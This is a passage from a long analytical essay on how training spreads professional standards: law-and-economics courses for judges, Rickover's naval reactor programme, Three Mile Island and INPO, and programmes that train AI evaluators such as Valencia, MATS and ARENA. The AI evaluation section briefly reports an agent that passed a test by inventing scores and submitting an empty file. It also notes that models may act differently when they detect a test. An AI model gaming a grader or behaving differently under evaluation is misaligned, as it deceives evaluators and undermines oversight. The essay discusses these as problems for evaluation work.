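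In the sample that other scholars had classified, circuit judges' votes outside labour and regulation hardly changed, so the course did not simply make judges more conservative about everything. Judges also became harsher in sentencing, which is harder to explain as the use of a neutral method. Criminal law was not a main part of the course, and economic reasoning could have led judges towards more prison, because it deters crime, or less, because it is expensive and stops people from working. Ash and colleagues see Friedman's influence in the smaller effect for drug crimes, 5 points compared with 8 for other crimes, but the estimate for drug crimes is so imprecise that the true effects could easily be the same.

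In an earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) said they could not tell whether the course had worked by teaching judges tools or by persuading them ideologically, and that both might be true. In the published article, they argue that economics was especially effective because it is a rigorous discipline. Academic standards limited what a lecturer could claim, they suggest, so he could persuade even judges who knew he favoured business. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of judges who took a two-week course in history or moral philosophy, so it cannot show that economics was more effective than other subjects.

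The lectures may not have been the only cause. The centre sent judges more reading afterwards and invited them to advanced courses. Republican appointees who had attended were also more likely than their colleagues to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, although the course may just have attracted judges who would have joined anyway.

### Whether the judges judged better

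A judicial opinion can use the language of economics and still be badly reasoned. Defenders of the courses can fairly cite research from 2011, which found that parties appealed less often against antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. Fewer appeals may mean that the decisions were better, or that the losing side expected the appeal judges, many of whom had taken the same course, to agree with the first ruling.

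Most of the other changes have no agreed measure of quality. People who think that environmental agencies often impose costs far above the benefits will see the extra votes against them as an improvement, while people who think the agencies protect those whom markets ignore will see the votes as harmful. Ash and colleagues leave this judgement to the reader. For prison sentences, a researcher could at least ask whether crime fell enough to justify the extra imprisonment, but their study did not measure crime.

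Anthony Alaimo, a district judge, said the course had made him a much better judge and had its greatest effect on "judicial discretion", the wide area in which a case could go either way. A mistaken lesson also does the most harm in that area, because neither a clear rule nor a higher court is likely to correct it.

### Training people who already have authority

If the study is right, Manne's judges changed how they decided cases after two or three weeks of training. They already had authority, so they could use what they had learned as soon as they got home, whereas Halsted's residents spent years learning to operate and then needed hospitals to appoint them. In the first section's model, the course therefore did not need several generations of pupils to have an effect. It taught a general way of thinking, which experienced professionals can learn from lectures and books much more easily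 than they can learn to sew up an artery.

Selection effects still limit the study's conclusions because the judges chose to attend. The study compares volunteers with other volunteers, so its results cannot be used to predict how the other half of the judiciary would have responded to a compulsory course. Judges also had unusual freedom to act on what they learned, whereas a manager who returns from a similar course may have a superior who wants everything done as before.

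The rise in prison sentences should concern anyone who runs such a course, because it came in a field the teachers had barely covered. Professionals who learn a new way of weighing costs may apply it to any decision they control. An organiser who checked only whether judges understood the economics or ruled differently on antitrust would have missed a change that affected the liberty of thousands of defendants.

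## Nuclear navy officers and the civilian power industry

Manne's judges could apply their training as soon as they got home, but veterans of the US Navy's nuclear programme, which trains crews for reactor-powered submarines and ships, had much less authority when they took jobs in civilian power stations. They had passed one of the hardest courses in American engineering, but their new employers and the government regulator asked far less of them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted while navy veterans were at the controls. The power companies then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, and hired other navy veterans to run it. American plants ran much more reliably over the next two decades.

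### How Rickover chose his officers

In 1946 a few naval officers began to study nuclear propulsion at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Their leader, Captain Hyman Rickover, seemed close to retirement, but he became an admiral and ran the programme until 1982. Krahn argues in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that the way the programme chose and trained people mattered even more than its famous attention to technical detail. Krahn had worked at the programme's headquarters and was recommending its methods to the Department of Energy, so he had little reason to dwell on its faults.

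Rickover insisted on interviewing every officer and every headquarters engineer himself. Officers who would run ships had to come from the top half of their class, and headquarters engineers from the top tenth. Three senior staff members interviewed each candidate first, and might ask him to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics. They could not compare notes until they had all handed in written assessments, so one interviewer's impression could not sway the others. John Crawford, deputy manager from 1960 to 1963, describes the process in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*.

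Rickover's own interview was notoriously unpleasant. A former candidate recalls in Positively Naperville's *My Admiral Rickover Interview* (2026) that one leg of his chair was shorter than the rest, so he tilted forward and wobbled. The candidate believed Rickover wanted people who would resist a superior who told them to cut corners. According to Crawford, Rickover demanded complete candour and disliked answers meant to please him. One young officer declined to join because he planned to study in Switzerland, then returned a few days later to say he had changed his mind. Rickover sent him away, saying it was too late, but accepted him two days afterwards. Most candidates whom the first three interviewers liked got in, so those interviews probably mattered more to selection than Rickover's.

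The interviews also caught errors in the Navy's records. One candidate for second-in-command of an aircraft carrier had uniformly outstanding reports, but all three interviewers found him dull, and Crawford discovered that he had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. When Crawford telephoned the commander who had praised the candidate, the commander admitted that he had not seen enough of the man, did not think much of what he had seen, and had not wanted to spoil a good record.

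Many officers objected that one engineer could block so many careers, since no submariner Rickover rejected could expect to command a nuclear submarine. But Rickover controlled entry to the reactor crews. Everyone in them had to train first on a reactor on land, and he was responsible for the safety of those reactors to the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned them. His supporters in Congress also protected his interviews with candidates. He therefore had something close to a licensing power, which Johns Hopkins never had.

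### Training and repeated examination

New recruits spent six months studying subjects such as nuclear physics, metallurgy and radiation shielding, then six months at a prototype, a full working reactor on land. Rickover banned multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, trainees had to write essays and definitions or do calculations, and electricians had to learn the mechanical systems as well as their own. Officers practised every job in the plant, including those of enlisted sailors, before they could supervise a shift. About one in ten students failed academically despite careful selection.

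Officers and sailors who passed had to qualify again on their own ship, and an officer who wanted to run its engineering department had to pass written and oral examinations at headquarters. Future captains took a three-month course there, with even harder examinations. Each step had a time limit, and anyone who missed it left the programme for good. Krahn explains that submarines often had to keep radio silence, so a crew in trouble could not ask anyone ashore for help. The officers had to know the reason for each step in a procedure, because they might meet an emergency that no procedure covered.

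Rickover also held individuals responsible for faults. A headquarters engineer who had earned "signature authority" could approve changes to procedures and equipment throughout the fleet, and everyone knew who had made each decision. Rickover held the people who ran the training responsible too. No officer could fail the course without his personal approval, so that he could find out whether the student or the system was at fault.

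Rickover's standards spread to electricity companies mostly as an unplanned result of officers and sailors leaving the Navy. He did not design them for the power industry, and his interviewers looked for officers who meant to stay in the Navy because he did not want to lose expensively trained people to civilian companies. Crawford gathered in the early 1960s that Rickover expected his standards to spread to the rest of the Navy as his officers were promoted.

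### Navy veterans at Three Mile Island

The accident began early on 28 March 1979, when pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor. The operators wrongly concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The system had far too little water, and about half of the core melted.

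The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, noted that everyone in the control room at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had served on nuclear ships, and listed eight, five and four years of service. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney names four operators and describes them all as navy veterans. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had employed the men in the NRC's note since 1973 and had given them eight or nine weeks of simulator training. They had more experience than the rules required.

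President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Kemeny Commission found that the plant's training met the standard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and that its candidates scored above the national average on the licensing exams. The Kemeny Commission still judged the training inadequate, because the standard was shallow. The NRC set no minimum education for operators. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass the exam on the overall average, much as American doctors in 1906 could pass with a poor mark in anatomy.

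The simulator belonged to Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had supplied the reactor. It did not prepare operators for several failures at once, and it could not show the pressuriser filling while the pressure fell, which was what confused the men on duty. Metropolitan Edison's instructors had no better formal qualifications than their students, and the plant's senior managers took no part in training operators. Metropolitan Edison was content to know that the veterans had been through Rickover's programme. It did not check how well they had done there, and never asked their permission to see their navy records.

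Four men at one plant are too few to show that navy training was useless in civilian plants, since veterans elsewhere may have prevented accidents that nobody recorded. But the Navy had kept its crews competent by testing them repeatedly, and for these men that testing ended when they left. They had since worked for six years in a system that tested them on much less. Their plant was also much larger than a submarine's and had different faults to learn. They could not rewrite the examinations or make the manufacturer improve its simulator.

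Other investigators mostly agreed about the training. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed eight reports on the accident. Most blamed a combination of inadequate training, poor procedures, poor design and faulty equipment. The NRC had known of many of these problems for some time but had not considered most of them important. Loring Mills, an INPO spokesman, said in Time's *Lessons Learned in a Year* that the industry had been training people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly".

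### Putting the veterans in charge of inspections

The companies founded INPO in December 1979 and pay for all of its work. Its first chief executive was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice-admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. A colleague recalled in Nuclear News (2018) that Wilkinson set out to visit every American nuclear plant, then 70 to 80 sites, and attended the final meeting of every inspection. Zack Pate, who succeeded him in 1984, had commanded nuclear submarines and worked directly for Rickover.

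In a letter to a historian, Pate (2015) set out how many people from Rickover's programme had moved into the civilian industry:

| Where they worked | People from the navy programme |
|---|---|
| INPO staff, about 1990 | 65 of about 400 |
| INPO's top executives, 1990 | 9 of 11 |
| INPO's chief executives, first 35 years | 6 of 7 |
| Power companies, mid-1990s | More than a dozen retired admirals |
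| Control rooms of some plants, early 1990s | More than half of the operators |

Navy veterans made up about 16 per cent of INPO's staff but held most of its senior posts. Navy veterans had also staffed the control room at Three Mile Island, but they had no say in the standard there. In the first section's model, veterans who moved to INPO had a much higher *k*, the number of people each veteran could train or correct, because INPO's inspectors visited every nuclear plant in the country.

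An INPO team usually spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work, reviewing records and asking why problems have gone uncorrected. Some members are on loan from other power companies. They have run shifts themselves, so they can tell whether a shift is being run carefully, and they take any good practices they see back to their own companies. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

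INPO's ratings are confidential, but at a yearly meeting the head of INPO read them out to the leaders of all the companies. A failing chief executive cared most about the opinion of these peers, so a low score read out in front of them was harder to ignore than a critical report.

INPO also took over much of the work of raising training standards. From 1985 its National Academy for Nuclear Training accredited each plant's programmes, and a board that included people from outside the industry decided whether the programmes met the standard. Plants had to renew their accreditation every few years. The NRC at first relied on this system instead of writing detailed rules of its own. In 1990 a federal court ruled that Congress had required the agency to regulate training. The NRC issued a rule in 1993 but continued to accept INPO's accreditation as a way to comply.

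Insurance added a financial penalty. The companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. It requires them to belong to INPO and can consider INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Even managers who did not care what retired submariners thought therefore had a reason to listen, because coercive pressure reinforced the normative pressure of shared training.

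### Peach Bottom

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the first detailed account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island. Rees concludes from more than a hundred interviews that INPO was a powerful force for change and a surprising success for self-regulation. The shutdown of the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of that view, because INPO knew the plant was in trouble well before the NRC closed it.

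Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology* quotes from an INPO inspection before the shutdown. The group campaigns on nuclear safety, so its selection may be harsh, but the words are INPO's. The inspectors counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, and found several operators reading material unrelated to their work. Pate warned the company that poor control of radioactive contamination could lead to a serious event. He added that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change. Like Rickover, he held one person responsible for a fault in a large organisation.

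The warning failed, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Three Mile Island Alert, they had also played video games and fought with rubber bands and paper balls. The group suggests that the company was paying more attention to Limerick, the new nuclear plant it was building nearby. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's executives and blamed sloppy management. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called it the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard Zech give.

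INPO returned in October and found little sign that senior managers had accepted responsibility. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, and described the conduct of its shifts as a major breakdown in management. Early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired sooner than planned. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the shutdown's cost to the company at about $250 million, mainly for plant changes and replacement electricity. That was far more than the NRC's fine of $1.25 million, which was the largest in the agency's history.

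Peer pressure alone did not work at Peach Bottom. INPO found the problems and told the company privately, but operators kept sleeping on duty until the government shut down the plant, cutting off its income. INPO's criticism probably mattered more afterwards, when the executives needed to persuade both the regulator and their own board that they could run a reactor. Nobody can say whether the executives would have left without the criticism, because Zech was blaming them too.

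Zech and Pate both came from Rickover's programme, which may explain why neither was satisfied with punishing only the operators who had fallen asleep. Shared training could also make a regulator and an industry body too comfortable with each other, but there is little sign of that at Peach Bottom.

### How much safer the plants became

The most commonly cited figure is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns, or scrams, in which safety systems stop a reactor because something has gone wrong. In 1980 American reactors averaged roughly seven scrams each in about a year of operation. By the mid-1990s the average was around one. The plants' electricity output also rose, from about 56 per cent of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88 per cent in 2000.

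Scrams are useful to count because they happen often enough to reveal a trend, while serious accidents are too rare. But a scram is a safety system working as intended. Owners can reduce the number by improving maintenance and operator training, or by changing the settings that trigger a shutdown, which may or may not be safe. Fewer scrams and higher output show that the plants became more reliable, but are only indirect evidence that a meltdown became less likely.

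Several other changes could have produced the same improvement. The NRC ordered many alterations after Three Mile Island, and dozens of new reactors got past the faults of their first years. Owners replaced unreliable parts and, from the late 1980s, closed around ten older or troubled reactors, which raised the average performance of the rest. In the 1990s several states began to open their electricity markets to competition, so each extra day of operation was worth more to the owner. Companies that ran many reactors also bought plants from companies that ran one.

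Pate's comparison with other countries addresses part of this problem. He recalled that in the 1970s and early 1980s American plants performed among the worst in the two dozen or so countries with nuclear power, and that by 2015 they were among the best. Other countries could also get better equipment, so equipment is unlikely to explain the change in rank. But Pate had led INPO, and he gives no figures for the ranking. The comparison also cannot separate INPO's effect from the effects of the NRC's new rules or changes in American electricity markets, and American plants had more room to rise because they started near the bottom.

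INPO's effect can't be cleanly separated from that of the NRC's stricter rules, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO and Three Mile Island affected the whole industry at once, leaving no comparison group. Scrams fell quickly in the 1980s, before the sales and market reforms of the following decade, and this timing fits both explanations equally well. INPO's inspections probably account for some of the improvement in daily work, such as maintenance and the conduct of shifts, which regulators find hard to specify in rules.

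### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

Confidential inspections make people more willing to admit mistakes, because the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But they also keep people who live near a plant from finding out that experts have rated it badly. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain reports that INPO had given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not usually make them public.

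This would matter less if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were strict, but critics doubted that it was. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reported that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring plants to do anything. Some of those decisions may have been right, since a safety issue can turn out to be less serious than it looked. But a private inspector can push a reluctant company only if the company believes the regulator will act, and the report gave companies reason to doubt that it would.

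The navy veterans' network adds to the concern about independence. In 1989 INPO was helping to found an international version of itself, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). A few weeks before WANO's inaugural meeting in Moscow, an official at the Department of Energy ordered INPO to stop. Pate reached the energy secretary, James Watkins, at home that Saturday, saw him early on Monday and left with a signed letter cancelling the order. Watkins was a retired admiral who had once held the same job under Rickover as Pate. WANO was a sensible response to the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, and Pate tells the story to show how useful the Rickover connection was. It also shows that two men with a shared past could overturn an objection from inside the government in a single meeting. Two other admirals from the programme, Zech and then Kenneth Carr, chaired the NRC until 1991, and a third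 led INPO's international work.

The worst lapse came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The coolant had leaked for years and left signs, including rust in air filters, but the company had put off properly cleaning and examining the lid. INPO's inspectors had visited the plant regularly without grasping the danger. The NRC missed it too, and had let the reactor run for some weeks past the date by which its staff had wanted an inspection.

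Scram counts and output figures could not reveal the weakness at Davis-Besse, because a reactor can run steadily for months while its lid corrodes. Managers proud of a long run may even be less willing to shut the reactor down and inspect it. INPO told every plant to check for similar problems. In 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture, meaning an organisation in which people put safety ahead of production and feel able to report problems. It also began to look for these qualities in its inspections, though they are much harder to judge than whether a valve works. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. The episode weakens the claim that INPO had already made the industry police itself reliably.

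### Why the companies cooperated

Companies that owned well-run plants cared about badly run ones mainly because another company's mistake could cost them billions of dollars, however good their own operators were. The title of Rees's book refers to this risk. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made the owners of other reactors by the same manufacturer shut them down for changes, and for almost a year and a half it licensed no new plants to run at full power. People who lived near any reactor had reason to fear it.

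Since 1975, the law has required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any American plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. The contribution was at first capped at $5 million per reactor. That was too little to explain why the companies founded INPO in 1979, when they had more to fear from regulators and public opinion than from their share of the damages. Congress raised the cap to $63 million in 1988, or almost $7 billion in total for about 110 reactors. Frontier AI developers also suffer when one company's incident alarms the public, but they have no comparable duty to share the cost.

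The companies also gave up less by sharing information than rivals in most industries would. In 1979 each sold electricity in its own territory at prices that state officials approved, so it lost no customers by teaching a neighbour how to prevent scrams. The companies were in a similar position to the government laboratory in Collins's study of lasers, which could be generous to the universities because they were no threat to it. INPO survived when some states later introduced competition, perhaps because the companies had already shared information for almost twenty years and an accident would still have hurt them all.

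INPO also had few companies to keep track of, and all of them planned to run the same large, expensive plants for decades, so a company that cheated would have to face the same people the next year. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO representative Jeff Place explains that members still send it data on equipment, power output and safety events, which INPO turns into measures that plants can use to compare themselves. Place also says INPO wants to help companies that are new to nuclear power.

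In April 2026, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. They did not live through Three Mile Island, and a company that has yet to finish a reactor has less to lose by refusing an inspection than an owner with ten running. But an accident at a start-up's plant could damage every other company in the industry.

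## Programmes that train AI evaluators

The American nuclear companies staffed their inspectorate with people the Navy had spent years training. AI developers and governments have no comparable source of evaluators. A few programmes have begun to train them, mostly in one to five months, but even one of the best known has only about 450 alumni.

### What evaluators need to be able to do

To find out whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack without human help, evaluators at a government institute have to turn that question into tasks, run the model on them and say how far to trust the results. The score can look credible even if they make a mistake at one of these steps.

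AI evaluators first have to choose what to measure, and the developer's own choices are a poor guide. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter issue summarising new research, describes a preprint that catalogued 231 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) from 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63 per cent appeared in only one developer's releases, and the same test could be presented as a measure of different abilities in different releases. The newsletter also describes how CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did well on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, but worse on a private set that CAISI had committed to in advance.

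The tasks are hard to build. Some tests give an AI agent a point for clicking "Save" without checking that the database has changed. BenchGuard, which used AI models to audit tests of this kind, found that many apparent failures by agents were caused by faults in the test, such as instructions that pointed to the wrong file. In another test, the grader checked only whether an agent's results looked valid, and one agent passed by inventing its scores and submitting an empty file.

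Evaluators also have to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail because a task is beyond it, or because the evaluator wrote a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. Evaluators can often tell which from the record of the attempt, but only if they know what a better attempt would look like. Elicitation is harder if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. For this reason Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, has argued that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings.

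Some tests are dangerous to run. An agent that is good at hacking has to be tested in an environment where a successful attack harms nobody, and the evaluator has to check before the test starts that the agent cannot reach a real company's computers.

Evaluators then need statistics to interpret the results. If a model completes 30 of 50 tasks, the standard error of its 60 per cent score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is therefore about 46 to 74 per cent, and a rival that scored 70 per cent might be no better. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 50 were ten tasks in five nearly identical versions each, the interval would widen to about 30 to 90 per cent. Such duplicates are common. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) mentions a study that found 740 near-copies in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice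 test.

Evaluators have to report the limits of their tests. "The model failed these 50 tasks with these tools" is a much weaker claim than "the model cannot do this". They should also disclose anything that might have biased the result. The June newsletter describes a test of how well 22 models avoid behaving like a clingy romantic partner. A Claude model did all the grading, and Claude models came first in four of the nine categories. Those rankings may be deserved, but readers need to know which model did the grading.

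### What they can learn from reading

Much of the material for training AI evaluators is already in print. Textbooks cover the statistics, and psychologists have written for decades about whether tests measure what their designers intended. In 2026 a group called Evals-Consensus published guidance on how to construct, document and report evaluations, after a public consultation and several rounds of expert opinion. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a network of government institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the European Union, has also issued a best-practice document.

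Evaluators find it harder to learn from reading how to spot faults in their own tests. The laser builders Collins studied knew they had failed because the laser did not fire, whereas a broken evaluation still produces a score. One good reason for supervised practice is that a beginner may not suspect the grader, the prompt or the time limit until a more experienced colleague asks to see the model's output.

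The need for these programmes may shrink. An evaluation can leave a complete record of what the model did, so a teacher can take pupils through a failure step by step, much as Topgun's instructors did once they had replays. Other groups can study the same record years later. BenchGuard found faults that expert reviewers had missed, for under $15 a run, so beginners can already get some of the criticism a teacher would give from an automated tool.

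### The Valencia programme

The International Programme on AI Evaluation ran from February to May 2026 and tried to teach evaluation as an academic subject. Its founder is José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Technical University of Valencia and director of research at a Cambridge centre for the study of intelligence. Mason-Williams (2026) describes the programme in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*. He was one of 40 fellows chosen from more than 600 applicants.

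The course took 150 hours. *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*, published by ValgrAI, the Valencian graduate school that sponsored the course, lists 90 hours online, 20 of hands-on courses and 40 in a final capstone week in Valencia. Graduates received a diploma worth 15 credits in the European system, equal to a quarter of a full year of study. Fellows were expected to work about 20 hours a week, so they did much of the work outside the timetable. Each part of the course combined teaching with a small project. Teams then carried out an original evaluation under a mentor and presented it in Valencia.

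Coefficient Giving paid for tuition and for travel and accommodation during the week in Valencia, but fellows paid for their own insurance and any visa fees. Muehlhauser wrote his survey of young fields for this grant-maker when it was called Open Philanthropy, and the programme uses several of the methods he listed. The teachers came from universities in Europe, the United States and China, and from government bodies, independent evaluators and companies.

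The organisers argued that safety institutes and leading developers could not find enough people who knew how to evaluate AI. They also argued that people could learn about AI safety through intensive short courses, online courses or mentored research, but not through a university qualification, which the organisers thought would give decision-makers a more reliable signal of competence. They wanted to turn the pilot into a full master's degree in the following academic year.

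The second argument is reasonable but premature. Patients could learn little from an American medical diploma until an outside body had graded the schools, and no equivalent body yet vouches for courses in AI evaluation. For now, an employer learns from the diploma mainly that its holder was selected from a pool of at least 15 applicants for each place, which is useful but does not show how much the course taught them.

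It is too early to judge the results. In May the newsletter, which Hernández-Orallo also founded, announced that a "30+ cohort" had reached the capstone week. Some of the 40 may have dropped out or been unable to travel, or the writer may have been rounding. Mason-Williams is enthusiastic and says he now asks more carefully whether a test measures what it should, but he was already doing a doctorate on AI when he applied. He presented work from AgentGuard, a collaboration with Microsoft Research that Hernández-Orallo lists among his projects (*José Hernández-Orallo*). If other fellows' work was also this close to their teachers' research, the programme was more of an apprenticeship than its timetable suggests.

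The organisers do not seem to have published figures on graduates' jobs. On their website they invite people to join "the next cohort", but in July 2026 Hernández-Orallo's page gave no date for one, and by early October there was no public sign of the master's degree.

### MATS, ARENA and other routes

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, and ARENA is a course in the engineering skills needed for that research. Evaluation organisations hire from both, though neither trains only evaluators.

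| Programme | Length | Recent size | How people learn | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | 150 hours over four months | 40 admitted | Classes, small projects and a team evaluation | None yet |
| MATS | 10 weeks from autumn 2026, previously 12 | About 120 per cohort | A research project under a mentor | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | 26 in May–June 2026 | Intensive machine-learning course | Alumni include engineers at evaluation organisations |

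MATS has the most mentoring of these programmes, placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For autumn 2026, it offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and moved to three cohorts a year. Its acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Among applicants who completed every stage of the application, the 2025 rate was about 7 per cent.

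ARENA is shorter and smaller. Its three most recent cohorts had 27, 29 and 26 participants. Participants in the latest cohort rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10 on average, and ARENA judged that the course had met its own four criteria for success. Enjoyment ratings are weak evidence of whether participants can now design a sound test. ARENA lists alumni who became engineers at Apollo Research, at METR, another independent evaluator, and at UK AISI. Others went on to MATS. Both programmes can therefore count the same person's job as a success, so adding their figures together could count some people twice.

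According to MATS, about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have co-founded a start-up in the field. In a later announcement, MATS specified that these shares cover only people who finished before 2025. The restriction is sensible because recent fellows have had little time to find work, but it excludes many of the 446 fellows in the same announcement.

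Surveys of these programmes' alumni also need careful interpretation. In 2024, 72 MATS alumni answered a survey, a response rate of 46 per cent of the roughly 157 who received it. MATS reports that 54 per cent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. That is about 39 people, or a quarter of those who received the survey. The true share could be much higher, because the outcomes of those who did not reply are unknown. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, but MATS warns in its own analysis that they were mostly the more engaged and successful alumni, and that their opinions about what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

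None of these figures has a control group, and people who can beat 20 other applicants to a place would often have found good jobs anyway. Researchers who assessed AI Safety Camp, which introduces newcomers to the field through short team projects, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers. MATS's 80 per cent could be higher because its training is better, its selection is stricter or its definition of success is looser.

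In summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. Previously, each group of mentors had reviewed its own. If MATS kept the scores, it could now better test the programme's effect by comparing the careers of applicants just above and just below the cutoff over a few years.

Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers spend several months on safety research with the company's staff as mentors. Fellows learn from people who work on frontier models every day, which few independent programmes can offer. But the company can also recruit from the fellowship, so a count of fellows who later got safety jobs would partly measure Anthropic's own hiring.

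Some people learn on secondment, when their employer lends them to a government institute for a fixed period. What they learn depends heavily on the institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined the records of joint testing exercises to find out which institutes had run models themselves. Singapore ran the main tests in several languages and wrote the guide for the people who marked the answers. Japan translated the questions into ten languages and ran its own tests, Australia ran tests in Mandarin, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. France contributed a cyber benchmark and helped with the analysis, but there was no record of it running models. For the United States, the study found only comments on the cyber analysis, though it rated that evidence as weak. A person seconded to an institute that mainly comments on other people's tests would miss much of the supervised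 practice that makes a secondment worthwhile.

### How many graduates go on to train others

In the first section's model, *a* is the share of graduates who train others. MATS's figure of 80 per cent does not measure this, because most jobs in AI safety do not involve training anyone. The 10 per cent who founded start-ups are a better starting point for estimating it, since founders hire people and show them how to work.

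With the first section's invented values (six pupils each, 80 per cent of whom keep to the standard), founders alone would give a factor of 0.1 × 6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the practice would fade. To keep it going, each founder would need to train more than ten people who kept to the standard. Some may well do so. For example, MATS alumni co-founded Apollo Research, whose researchers have since taught in Valencia and mentored new MATS fellows. Many other alumni must supervise junior colleagues without having founded anything, so the real *a* is above 0.1. Under the same assumptions, the practice would spread if *a* were more than about 0.21.

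The master's degree would matter more than the diploma for the Valencia programme. If a tenth of its 40 graduates go on to teach, those four people could do little in isolation. A permanent degree would give them salaried posts and perhaps 30 new students a year. Chile's Chicago-trained economists had this advantage once they controlled a faculty, but the Brazilian law teachers never got it.

Evaluators usually supply evidence to executives, who decide whether to release a model. MATS's headline figures do not show how many alumni can delay a release or even insist on another week of testing. Evaluators without that power are in much the same position as the navy veterans in the control room at Three Mile Island, who could not change the plant's standards.

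Hernández-Orallo, a teacher, is the clearest example of someone in a post with authority. He sits on a committee of 60 experts who advise the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and their risks. This role may let him influence how companies are tested long before any of his students do.

### Developers hire the graduates

AI developers and independent evaluators want the same people, and developers can usually pay more. In MATS's 2024 survey, two alumni described their work as pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the main stage in which a company builds a model's general abilities, so at least part of these graduates' work had moved from checking powerful systems to making them. They are a small part of the total, but the headline placement figure combines jobs at developers with jobs at independent bodies, so it does not show how many alumni went to developers.

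One critic within the field thinks the harm goes beyond lost staff. He argues that researchers who join the developers come under pressure to understate the risks, and that programmes that expand quickly mostly supply these companies with workers. MATS's leadership disagrees and wants more safety researchers inside companies such as Anthropic, as well as more independent organisations.

A graduate who works for an AI developer can see unreleased models and stop a bad test before anyone relies on it. This helps the public if the company listens, but it does not replace an outside check, because an employee may be unable to publish an unwelcome result. In most of the earlier cases, graduates strengthened professional standards when they gained control of a department or an inspectorate. A job on a developer's safety team may or may not give them that kind of control.

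MATS's autumn 2026 cohort includes a new track for people who want to found organisations, which is a partial answer because it could create more independent employers. The critic expects many safety start-ups to end up selling training material to the large developers, and he may be right, since developers are the richest customers. Independent bodies would need their own steady funding to keep experienced staff. A simpler first step would be for every programme to publish where its graduates work one year and five years after they finish, separating developers, governments and independent evaluators.

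### Shared teachers and one large funder

Halsted's pupils spread both his careful surgical technique and his needlessly destructive mastectomy. Evaluators who learn from the same few people could likewise learn to overlook the same problems, and every test they later design might miss those problems too.

The programmes draw on a small group of organisations. The Valencia programme lists teachers from nine organisations outside the universities, and five of these also supply mentors to MATS: UK AISI, RAND, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. Coefficient Giving paid for the Valencia programme and for a new test of AI research skills described below, and under its earlier name it funded one of Hernández-Orallo's projects in Cambridge. A funder can narrow a field without telling anyone what to conclude, by supporting people whose approach it already finds convincing, as the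 donors to Manne's courses did. A field with one large funder can also shrink suddenly, as the Brazilian law course did when American money ran out.

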